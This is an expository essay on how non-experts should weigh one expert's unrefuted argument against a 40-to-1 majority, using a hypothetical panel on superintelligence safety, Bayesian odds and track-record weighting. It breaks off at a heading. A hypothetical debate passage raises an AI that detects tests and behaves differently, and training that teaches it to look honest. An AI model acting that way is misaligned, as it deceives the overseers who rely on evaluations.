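# Weighing a lone expert's strong argument against majority expert opinion

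## What is being weighed when one expert argues against many?

When experts disagree, the people who rely on them can judge by the experts' arguments and by the number of experts on each side. These usually favor the same conclusion, but sometimes a single expert offers a strong argument for a conclusion that nearly all the others reject. Suppose 41 experts examine a company's plan to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Forty say the system will be safe. The other publishes an argument that it will be unsafe, and no one has given a rebuttal that competent critics accept. How confident should someone who learns this be that the system is safe?

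The case is hypothetical. Real AI researchers do not agree 40 to 1 that such systems are safe, and two of the most prominent, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have called for a prohibition on building them. The description deliberately leaves open whether the forty have read the argument, whether they reached their verdicts separately, how sure each of them is, and whether the dissenter has a good record. An unrefuted argument may still be unsound, since critics may not have had time to answer it.

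In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) traces the general worry about whom to trust back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Sustained philosophical work on disagreement began only in the 21st century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018).

### A consensus condition with no counting rule

The running case has a practical counterpart in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on the statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep it under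 control, and until the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full one-sentence text. The institute's list of open letters shows 134,015 signatures.

That sentence gives no rule for determining whether a consensus exists. It sets no threshold, doesn't define who counts as a scientist for this purpose, and includes no procedure for handling a dissenter whose argument is unanswered. Most people would call 40 out of 41, or 97.6 percent, broad, but the wording also allows someone to argue that scientists have not reached a consensus on safety while a published reason to expect disaster remains unanswered.

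The public seems to want expert agreement too, without a clearer idea of what it would consist of. Hardin reports that in a US poll the institute released alongside the Statement, 64 percent of respondents wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

Small differences in wording can change whether a lone expert counts as part of a consensus. In March 2026 a coalition published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose text appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. The Declaration includes nearly the same condition as the Statement, but requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *can* be done safely, rather than that it *will* be. A dissenter who grants that somebody could build a safe superintelligence, but denies that this company is about to, would be part of the Declaration's consensus but not the Statement's.

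### The terms

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, treated as a probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80 percent confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. A commuter who thinks her bus comes on time four days in five, and knows nothing special about today, might have a credence of 0.8 that it will come on time this morning.

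Experts who all say "safe" may differ in how confident they are. One of the forty may hold a credence of 0.6 that the system is safe and another 0.999, but a headcount treats their votes the same. And the fact that 97.6 percent of the panel says "safe" doesn't mean that the right credence is 0.976. Much of the problem is working out what credence the vote supports.

First-order evidence is the facts and arguments that bear directly on a question. Higher-order evidence bears on how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. An example from the philosopher David Christensen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement, contains both. Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly with a 20 percent tip. One does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each owes $43. Then a friend with an equally good record at such sums says that each owes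 $45. The total on the bill is first-order evidence, and her answer is higher-order evidence because it gives him a reason to suspect his own arithmetic. Christensen thinks he should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

In the running case, the dissenter's argument is first-order evidence and the forty verdicts are higher-order evidence. The absence of a rebuttal is also higher-order evidence, because it is a fact about how well the critics have answered the argument, and someone who has never read the argument can know it.

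Philosophers disagree about what an expert's verdict is evidence of. In 2005 work covered in the same entry, Kelly distinguishes the claim that a proposition is true from the claim that a body of evidence supports it well. Kelly argued that a competent person's belief bears only on the second claim, because the belief already rests on that evidence and adding it would count the evidence twice. On that view, a reader could learn something from the forty verdicts about how good the case for safety is, but nothing further about safety itself.

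A novice is someone who cannot judge the disputed question from their own knowledge of the field. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror has no opinion of her own about who did it, but she can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

For Goldman, an expert in a field has a substantial number of true beliefs about it, far more than most people have, and the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. A good mechanic, for example, knows engines and can also diagnose a noise she has never heard before. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, which covers anyone who knows the evidence thoroughly and knows how prominent colleagues have reacted to it, even if their own conclusions are largely wrong. The 41 panellists should count as experts in this weaker sense, because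 if being badly wrong about AI safety disqualified someone, nobody could choose the panel without first knowing the answer.

Epistemic peers are people equally well placed to answer a question, which can mean two things. Accuracy peers are equally likely to be right. Two sisters trying to remember the name of a town they visited as children are accuracy peers if their memories of such things have proved about equally good. Rationality peers are equally likely to reason well. Two hikers who read maps with equal care are rationality peers even if one has a map that is thirty years out of date, though the other is more likely to find the hut. The distinction matters for the panel because the forty could reason as well as the dissenter but lack evidence she has, or she could lack evidence they have.

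People can be accuracy peers without matching on every point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists factors that affect how likely someone is to be right, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distraction and bias, and allows that an advantage in one can make up for a weakness in another. In most real disagreements, the parties do not know how they compare.

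### How far evidence should move a credence

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should change a credence. It is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

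new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, applies the rule to a blood test for prostate cancer. The patient is 80 years old, and Habibzadeh assumes a probability of 0.8 that he has the disease before the test, so the old odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The test comes back positive for 72 percent of men with the cancer and 7 percent of men without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 72 / 7, or about 10.3. The new odds are 4 × 10.3 = 41.2. Dividing the odds by themselves plus one converts them back to a probability, 41.2 / 42.2, or about 0.98.

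Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such men, 800 have the cancer and 576 of those test positive, while 200 do not have it and 14 of those test positive, so 576 of the 590 positive results are correct. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3 and would have cut the odds of cancer from 4:1 to 1.2:1, a probability of 55 percent.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. For a man whose odds of being ill were 1 to 100 before the test, the same positive result would raise them only to about 1 to 10, and he would probably be healthy. Two people can therefore agree completely on how strong a piece of evidence is and still reach very different conclusions. If one reader of the dissenter's paper began by thinking superintelligence almost certainly safe and another began undecided, the paper may shift both readers' odds by the same factor and leave them disagreeing.

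An expert's verdict has a likelihood ratio, just as a blood test does. Suppose an expert would call nine in ten safe systems "safe", and three in ten unsafe ones. Her "safe" has a ratio of 3, so it should turn even odds of safety into 3 to 1. A colleague who calls every system "safe" has a ratio of 1, so his verdict should move nobody, however much he knows. These figures are invented, and nobody can calculate real ones for superintelligence, because no one has yet built one to check the verdicts against. Thinking in likelihood ratios is still useful there, because it shows which numbers people are assuming when they call the majority, or the lone expert's argument, decisive.

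We can add a second piece of evidence by multiplying again, provided that the two are conditionally independent, meaning that if we already knew the truth, learning one would not change the probability of the other. Two results from running the same blood sample through the same faulty machine would fail this condition. It is hard to say whether the opinions of forty experts meet it.

### Who is asking

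The right response to the panel may depend on who is responding. A novice, such as a voter with no training in AI, can count the panellists and find out who employs them. She can also read the dissenter's paper, but if it persuades her, she has mainly learned that it persuades people who cannot check it. Goldman set out to explain how such a person could reasonably prefer one expert to another.

A fellow expert, unlike a novice, can go through the argument and look for the mistake. Goldman treats this as a separate problem and draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of how scientists "calibrate" one another. A scientist compares a colleague's claims with her own views, or relies on the opinion of a third scientist whom she has already assessed in that way. Either way, she starts from her own beliefs about the field, and a novice has no such beliefs to start from.

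This is both an advantage and a danger, since a confident expert can use her own conclusion to discount anyone who rejects it. Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement illustrate this. In one, a man is very confident that global warming is happening and regards Taylor as just as likely as he is to judge the matter correctly. Yet when he imagines learning that she denies it, he puts the chance that he is right and she is wrong at over 95 percent. In the other, two students know that whenever their answers to mathematics homework have differed, each has been right 40 percent of the time and both have been wrong 20 percent of the time. When they differ again, neither has reason to favour his or her own answer.

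Members of the forty could see the dissenter either way. They may have considered her their equal for years and still feel sure, when they hear her conclusion, that she has made a mistake. That confidence is more reasonable if it rests on a track record of past disagreements, like the students', than if it rests on the strength of their conviction.

The last asker is a body that must decide for others. Such bodies may soon exist. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a U.S. Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and require companies to get federal approval before deploying other advanced AI systems, though it faces long odds in Congress. An official in such a department would have to give public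 reasons for her decision, not just a private hunch about who is right, and judge the next company's application by the same standard. Unlike a voter, she could require the forty to answer the argument in writing before she ruled.

How much expert opinion matters to a body like this depends on the law it works under. Under a permanent prohibition, no expert consensus would lift the ban. In Britain, Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a private member's bill, also from September 2026, that defines artificial superintelligence partly by its capability to neutralise or circumvent human authorities and thereby seriously damage national security. Because that definition includes danger, experts who thought a planned system safe would in effect be arguing that the ban did not cover it. The Statement's signatories chose a conditional prohibition, under which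 the weight given to one dissent against forty could decide the outcome.

### Believing and doing

A person can be fairly sure of something and sensibly refuse to act on it. Someone who is 95 percent confident that a mushroom is edible should normally not eat it. The same holds for the panel. Suppose that, after taking everything into account, a regulator puts the odds that the system is unsafe at 1 to 40. (She does not get this figure from the headcount.) If she weighs each outcome by its probability, she should refuse permission whenever she thinks the disaster would be more than forty times as bad as a safe superintelligence would be good. A colleague with the same credence but a lower estimate of the damage could grant it, and the two would be disagreeing about the stakes, not about how to treat experts.

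Belief also allows a third option, suspending judgment, that action does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a doctor, Laksha, who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues all agree it is a close call. She can suspend judgment on which treatment is better, and probably should, but the patient goes without surgery until she decides.

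A regulator who cannot decide about the 40-to-1 panel is in Laksha's position. Under the rule the Statement's signatories want, the prohibition stays in place while she deliberates. Where no law forbids the project, the company can keep building in the meantime.

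## Can a non-expert tell which of two experts to believe?

Suppose one of the forty debates the dissenter on television. A viewer with no training in AI hears two qualified people contradict each other and has to decide which to believe. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that when laypeople rely on an expert, they do so blindly. He thought they could still gain knowledge this way if they relied on the right person. But "blindly" suggests that they have no good reason to trust this expert over another.

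Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have reasons to think they are good. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's explanation may know that most of his earlier patients recovered. In one of Goldman's own examples, someone on the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether you should believe the speaker depends partly on whether he is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old child.

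The viewer cannot believe both speakers, so she cannot rely on the principle, held by some philosophers, that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. She needs evidence about the speakers, and Goldman lists five sources of it: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

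### What a novice can learn from the arguments

Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument esoteric if it belongs to the field and a novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and a novice may be able to check them. If the dissenter says that the company will release the system in March, the viewer can look that up. If she says that the system behaves differently when it detects a test, the viewer understands the claim but has no way to check it. Most of the statements that matter in an expert's argument are esoteric, and novices also have trouble judging how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

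For this reason, a novice rarely gets what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, where she believes an argument's conclusion because she has good grounds for accepting the premises and for thinking they support it. She may still get indirect justification by inferring from how one expert argues that this expert knows more than the other.

In a hypothetical debate, Ben defends the majority view and Ana dissents. Ben says that the system passed every safety test. Ana replies that it can often distinguish tests from real use, so passing is weak evidence. Ben says that the company can always switch it off. Ana replies that customers will run copies on their own machines. She then makes her own argument that the people who grade the system's answers during training can reward only what looks honest to them, so they may be training it to look honest. Ben calls this speculation and goes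 back to the test results.

The viewer doesn't know whether any of these claims are true, but she can see that Ana answered both of Ben's points and that Ben never answered Ana's. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. The viewer reasons that Ana probably did better because she knows more about the subject or uses what she knows more skilfully, and that someone with more expertise is more likely to be right.

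Now suppose Ben has hired a media coach. When Ana makes her argument about training, he answers at once that it applied only to older methods and that researchers fixed the problem years ago. He may have made this up, but the viewer counts it as a reply, and Ana loses her advantage. Goldman's test has this weakness because it counts apparent rebuttals, which are all a novice can recognise. Goldman also considers quick, smooth answers a possible sign of expertise, but a much weaker one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much.

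Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a similar debate on German television in January 2019, when German cities were considering bans on diesel cars. A chest specialist and an epidemiologist argued about the legal limit on nitrogen oxides. The chest specialist was quick-witted and appealed to common sense. He had argued in print that if such small amounts were toxic, regular smokers, who inhale far more, would die within months. The epidemiologist answered awkwardly, with numbers and references to many studies. Both men were professors, and the audience didn't know what to think. Yet a quick online search would have shown that only the epidemiologist had done research on nitrogen oxides, and that most scientists in the field agreed with him.

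Grundmann concludes that a novice should give debating performance no substantial weight. If she only counts replies, a quack can supply them, and judging whether the replies are good requires the expertise she lacks. That seems right for a live debate. A written exchange is somewhat better, because Ana could ask Ben which paper solved the problem and the viewer could see whether he ever named one. Even then, the exchange doesn't settle how much weight an unanswered argument deserves.

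### Colleagues, credentials and money

The viewer can also find out what other experts think, and in this case they favour Ben by 40 to 1. Goldman accepts such a count as evidence only if the experts reached their opinions at least partly independently. A novice may also count people who lack the relevant expertise. In the German dispute, 113 others, most of them doctors, signed the chest specialist's paper, but their signatures are weak evidence if few of them had studied nitrogen oxides.

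Credentials such as degrees, professional accreditation and work experience are easy to look up. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because established members of a field certify newcomers who have learned the methods and facts that those members consider fundamental. A school of astrology could examine its students as strictly as a medical school does, so the value of a credential depends on how reliable the field itself is.

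Credentials also tend to be least useful in the longest disputes, because by then both sides have them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, notes that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. A credential also shows only what someone could do when they earned it. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Ana and Ben both needed good credentials to be on the panel.

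A non-expert can also find out fairly easily who pays an expert. To show that this matters, Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found that 38 percent of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

This gap doesn't prove that the companies' analysts were biased, since companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs they expected to do well. But suppose that the two groups studied equally good drugs, that half the drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion, and that no good drug received one. Then the company-sponsored analysts criticised only 10 percent of the bad drugs. When one of them doesn't criticise a drug, the likelihood ratio in favour of the drug is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, which is almost worthless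 as evidence. The nonprofit-sponsored analysts criticised 76 percent of the bad drugs, so the ratio for them is 1 / 0.24, or about 4.2.

Goldman says that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and no other basis for choosing, she should put more trust in the expert who seems unbiased. But often both have something to gain. Ben may own shares in the company, and Ana may have a book to sell. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to notice. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and then each colleague who backs them up gives the novice false reassurance.

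### Track records

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of that record without knowing the field, because a statement that only experts can assess now (an "esoteric" statement) may become one that anyone can check later (an "exoteric" one). In 2000, when Goldman was writing, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she has a way of knowing such things that they don't.

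Similarly, someone who can't say what is wrong with an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the technician leaves. Many of these successes are unlikely to be luck, because there were so many ways to fail. A doctor who picks a medicine that works, for example, has chosen it from tens of thousands. A few proven experts can also help a novice identify others, since they probably pass on some of their skill to the people they train and can say which of their colleagues are good.

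Track records are often unavailable, though. A juror can't investigate the past cases of two expert witnesses, and Grundmann adds that fields such as history, mathematics and philosophy don't produce the sort of predictions that outsiders could check. Even a visible success may not demonstrate the relevant skill. In Levy's example, new brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

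The viewer can't check whether superintelligence is safe until somebody has built one. For now, they can only check Ana's and Ben's predictions about other things, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a given year.

Complete and accurate records can mislead too. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to work out how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tossed the coin once and revised her opinion, some more carefully than others, and all of them could see how well everyone had predicted the tosses so far. When the scientists relied only on their own tosses, those with the best records soon tended to have the most accurate opinions. When Huang also let them move their opinions towards those of the best predictors, the community became less accurate, and a scientist's standing among her colleagues became a much worse guide to whether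 she was right.

Early on, some scientists had good records by luck. Others copied them, and soon everyone held similar opinions, which made the real experts hard to pick out. For example, if a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, someone who puts the chance at 72 percent has an average squared error only 0.0004 higher than someone who correctly says 70, so it would take a very long record to tell them apart.

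Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made the scientists in the model wait for 50 tosses before they listened to anyone. It improved less when half of them chose at random whom to listen to. The model is very simple and concerns experts who follow one another, so it doesn't give a novice a reason to ignore track records. But it does suggest that she should prefer long track records, and predictions that people made before they started copying the field's stars, because the expert whom the field most admires may just have been lucky early.

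### A formula for using track records

Goldman gave no procedure for turning track records into a judgment. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice*, proposes borrowing one from machine learning. The novice averages the experts' forecasts instead of choosing between them, and gives more weight to the experts whose past forecasts were better.

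In each round every expert makes a forecast, the novice combines them, and then everyone learns what happened. Each forecast receives a loss, which here runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible. For a yes-or-no question, the loss could be the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, so someone who gave rain a probability of 0.8 loses 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it doesn't. In the best-known version of the method, the weights are:

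weight of an expert = e^(−η × the expert's total loss so far)

The novice's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. The positive number η (eta) controls how quickly she discounts experts who do badly. Suppose η is 0.5 and, after some rounds, Ana has a total loss of 2 and Ben has 5. Ana's weight is then e^1.5, or about 4.5, times Ben's. If she now gives an event a probability of 0.8 and he gives it 0.3, the novice's forecast is about 0.71.

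The novice's regret is her total loss minus that of the best expert, whom she can identify only afterwards. For N experts and n rounds:

regret ≤ (ln N) / η + nη / 8

The best choice of η is √(8 ln N / n), which makes the limit √((n/2) ln N). *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, contains the proof, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the result. The limit holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to mislead the novice, provided that the average of two forecasts never has a larger loss than the average of their losses.

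The proof bounds the sum of all the weights from above and below. The sum starts at N, because each of the N experts begins with a weight of 1. When the novice has a loss, the experts she relied on did badly too, so the sum shrinks. In a round where she loses ℓ, it falls to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous size. But the sum can never fall below the best expert's weight, which is e^(−η × the best expert's total loss). Her total loss therefore can't be far above the best expert's, because the sum would then be smaller than one of the weights in it. Taking logarithms of both bounds and dividing by η gives the formula.

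For a panel of 41 experts, the guarantee comes to this:

| Questions scored | Most the novice can lose beyond the best expert | Per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 43.1 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 136 | 0.014 |

Total regret can grow, but more slowly than the number of questions, so the regret per question shrinks towards zero. These figures apply when the novice knows in advance how many questions there will be. If she doesn't, she can reduce η as she goes. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a limit of √(n ln N) on total regret for that case, or about 0.061 per question after 1,000 questions.

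On a single question, such as one about superintelligence, the guarantee is useless because nobody can lose more than 1 anyway. The weights don't help either, because they are all equal before anyone has a score. The novice's forecast is then the plain average of the experts' forecasts. If each of the forty gives the system a 0.95 probability of being safe and the dissenter gives it 0.05, that average is about 0.93.

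Herrmann says the novice needs a series of questions, everyone's forecasts in advance and, in the basic version, outcomes that she can verify. Wind-speed forecasting meets these conditions, and researchers have used versions of the method there. An AI regulator could meet some of them by asking the 41 panellists for forecasts about next year's systems. But the guarantee covers only the questions the novice scores, so an expert who predicts test results well could still be wrong about a system unlike any that came before.

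A regulator's decision also affects what she can observe. If she refuses permission, she never learns whether the system would have been safe, so she cannot score anyone's forecast that it would be. Herrmann suggests asking experts what would happen under each possible decision and treating the outcomes of the decisions she didn't make as missing data, but leaves the details for future work. The novice also cannot expect to do much better than her best expert, so if all 41 forecast poorly, she may too.

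### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

Levy argues in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis* that novices can't use Goldman's five sources as he hoped. Philosophers call an expert who judges a question outside her own field an epistemic trespasser. Someone who understands how viruses evolve, for instance, typically doesn't know enough to say whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If even experts become unreliable outside their own field, novices should expect to do no better. Levy thinks novices trespass in the same way when they choose between rival experts, because using each source means answering a question that only someone in the field can answer.

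A novice has to understand the subject to know whether Ana really answered Ben, for instance. Counting the experts on each side requires knowing whether they rely on one another too much, but scientists rely on one another all the time and usually should. A biologist accepts evolution without having checked most of the evidence herself. An outsider can't easily tell this kind of reliance from groupthink. Climate contrarians also accuse climate scientists of chasing grant money, and Levy doubts that a novice who is really undecided can work out whose interests do more damage.

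Levy agrees that people use these clues and sometimes gain knowledge from them. But he thinks people use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university, for example, trusts the professor it employs. People who reject climate science do the same, but they start by trusting less reliable institutions, and checking credentials more carefully wouldn't help them. He advises people to "trust well", and he would focus on improving the information around them, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach.

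Some evidence suggests that people already look for such clues. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, found no systematic study of how novices choose experts, but they draw on Hugo Mercier's review of how people judge what others tell them. People give weight to a speaker's past performance, to majority opinion and to whether the speaker has an incentive to be careful, much as Goldman would want. They are also more likely to accept claims that fit what they already believe. Two viewers of the same debate could therefore end up trusting different experts because one already found the idea of dangerous AI silly.

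How much of Goldman's account holds up depends partly on what we expect of it. Levy wants a test that could show that one novice trusts well and another badly. Goldman claimed less, calling his conclusion "decidedly mixed" and offering the five sources as fallible evidence. A clue with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is useful, even though someone who follows it will often be wrong. But Levy's examples give reason to think that in a bitter dispute, with skilled advocates on both sides, a novice's impression of who argued better has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Credentials can still rule out people with no training, and funding can still count when one side's interests are much greater.

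Track records withstand criticism better than the other ways of choosing between experts. Levy's main objection is that if a record were easy to check, people would already have checked it and settled the dispute. That may be true of climate change, which people have argued about for decades, but in a new dispute it's quite possible that nobody has yet checked who predicted what. The viewer would still have to trust whoever kept the record, but that requires much less trust than believing Ana or Ben about superintelligence.

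Grundmann has a simpler method, in which the viewer identifies the members of the scientific community and believes what most of them agree on. This would have worked for the German audience, since only one of the two speakers belonged to the relevant research community. In the panel's case, if Ana and Ben both belong to it, the viewer should side with the forty. Grundmann makes an exception if the viewer learns that the science isn't working properly, for example because the community shuts out certain positions. He also assumes that scientists usually reach their judgments independently.

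## When does another agreeing expert add evidence?

Ben, who defended the company's system on television, is one of the forty panellists who call it safe. Suppose the viewer then hears Carla, another of the forty, agree with him. Her agreement gives the viewer new evidence if she ran her own experiments, but if she only repeated what Ben told her, the viewer seems to have heard Ben's opinion twice.

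Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. An outsider who has already heard the guru learns nothing more about the subject from hearing one follower or a thousand. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when more people repeat it, if the listener knows that they all simply accepted what they heard.

If a guru is right nine times in ten, so is everyone who copies him, so we can't discount his followers on the grounds that they are unreliable. Goldman uses this point to criticise a method for combining opinions that Lehrer and Wagner published in 1981. Their method gives some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess, so a guru's view would gain weight with every follower he recruited.

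### What the second expert contributes

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Ben would call nine in ten safe systems "safe", and three in ten unsafe ones. His verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 3. For Ben and Carla together, the ratio is:

P(both say "safe" | safe) / P(both say "safe" | unsafe)

The vertical bar means "given that the system is". The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given that the one has happened. Applying this to the top and bottom of the fraction gives:

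ratio for both = Ben's ratio × P(Carla agrees | Ben says "safe", safe) / P(Carla agrees | Ben says "safe", unsafe)

Carla therefore contributes the fraction at the end. If she follows Ben blindly, she is certain to agree whether or not the system is safe, so the fraction is 1 / 1 and the ratio stays at 3. The ratio also stays at 3 if she agrees with 80 percent of his "safe" verdicts and is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right, because the fraction is then 0.8 / 0.8. In both cases, she is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector of Ben.

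The table applies the formula to 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe systems, with invented figures for Carla. The last column is for a viewer who began with even odds.

| How Carla reaches her verdict | Safe systems both call "safe" | Unsafe systems both call "safe" | Ratio | Credence that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats Ben's | 900 | 300 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Repeats Ben's 80 percent of the time, at random | 720 | 240 | 3 | 0.75 |
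| Checks Ben's reasoning, and accepts 95 percent of his correct "safe" verdicts and 60 percent of his mistaken ones | 855 | 180 | 4.75 | 0.83 |
| Works alone and is as accurate as Ben | 810 | 90 | 9 | 0.90 |

Carla's agreement adds evidence as long as she is more likely to agree with Ben when he is right than when he is wrong. This holds in the bottom row, where the two are fully conditionally independent, and also in the row above, where she depends on him a good deal.

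Two experts who are usually right will usually agree, even if they have never heard of each other, so frequent agreement doesn't show that they depend on each other. The relevant evidence of dependence is how often they agree on mistakes.

The fraction can also fall below 1. Suppose the company asks Carla for a public endorsement only when it has private doubts about Ben's verdict. Then she speaks up more often when he is wrong, and a viewer who knows this should become less confident in his verdict when she agrees.

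Goldman describes two ways Carla's agreement with Ben could add evidence. She might reach her view independently of him, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or she might listen to his reasons, think of objections he never considered, and agree only after answering them. Either way, she would have caught some mistakes if Ben had made them.

He thinks novices can often presume that scientists are at least partly independent, because scientists criticise one another's work. Someone who believed that scientists settle their views entirely by negotiation, and that nature has no influence on the result, could never presume this, because a claim's truth would never make a scientist more likely to accept it from a colleague.

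A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on one another. Goldman says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how each side forms its beliefs still shouldn't favour the creationists. He grants that numbers may be decisive when all or almost all of the other experts take one side, provided that each is slightly better than chance and somewhat independent of the others. He considers such splits rare, but the 40-to-1 panel is an example.

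### Should we presume independence?

If the viewer has no idea how Carla reached her verdict, the philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman, the viewer should treat Carla as independent of Ben until she learns otherwise. Pollock relied on the general principle that we may treat a factor as irrelevant to a probability if we know nothing about how it matters. If a drug cures 70 percent of patients and the next patient is left-handed, we still expect a 70 percent chance of a cure unless we have reason to think handedness makes a difference. Pollock thought we may likewise assume that Ben's opinion makes no difference to how likely Carla is to recognise a safe system.

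Goldman replied that this is a poor assumption about people in the same field. Even if Ben and Carla have never influenced each other, the same third person or group has very often influenced both. A novice can know this without knowing anything about Ben or Carla in particular.

Goldman's reply seems right, because Pollock's principle applies only where we are ignorant, and we know that people become experts by taking similar courses and reading the same papers. But this doesn't mean the viewer should assume that Carla's agreement with Ben adds no evidence. With the figures in the table, a viewer who knew only that the two were colleagues should put the ratio between 3 and 9, though the formula doesn't determine the exact value.

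### Followers as judges of experts

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) says that Goldman's formal argument depends on an "illegitimate assumption". He holds that an opinion can add evidence even when it depends wholly on one we have already counted.

In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain the objection that Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, so that Ben's opinion is worth the same however many people turn out to follow him. But the probabilities in his formula should represent what it is rational for the novice to believe on her evidence, and learning that someone follows Ben can change what it is rational to believe about him. In one of their examples, a meteorologist forecasts a cold day in Porto Alegre, and some apparently sensible people believe her because they know how well her earlier forecasts turned out. Even if these people are bad at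 forecasting the weather, they may be good at judging forecasters, so a newcomer to the city can learn from their trust in her.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen on the panel. Suppose the viewer thinks Ben is equally likely to be skilled or guessing. If he is skilled, he says "safe" for 90 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of unsafe ones. If he is guessing, he says "safe" half the time. If the viewer starts with even odds that the system is safe, her credence should rise to 0.7 when Ben says "safe". Now she learns that Carla, who hasn't looked at the system, accepts whatever Ben says about such things. Carla knows his earlier work, and she would follow a skilled expert 80 percent of the time but a guesser only 20 percent. The probability that Ben is skilled rises to 0.8, and the viewer's credence that the system is safe rises to 0.82.

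Goldman's equation still holds in this example. When Ben is right, he is more likely to be skilled, so Carla is more likely to be following him. For this viewer, Carla is therefore not a non-discriminating reflector, even though she takes Ben's word for everything. Coady gives us reason to reject the inference from Carla's complete reliance on Ben to the conclusion that her agreement adds no evidence.

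A novice choosing which expert to follow can count an expert's supporters as evidence if they are good at recognising expertise and would have abandoned him if he had been bad. The guru's followers don't meet the second condition, because they would have followed a bad guru just as loyally.

Such supporters can add only a limited amount of evidence, however. In the example, even a million people who had each checked Ben's earlier work could only convince the viewer that he was skilled. Her credence could then approach 0.9, the level a skilled expert's word justifies, but not exceed it. If she already knew that Ben was skilled, they would add nothing.

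They would also add little if they had judged Ben by his popularity. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar cafés may go into the fuller one, even though her guidebook slightly favours the other. The next person sees a still fuller café and does the same, and soon the crowd reflects only what the first few customers knew. Coady takes cascades to show what is true in Goldman's view, and ends with a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

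### Relying on someone while checking

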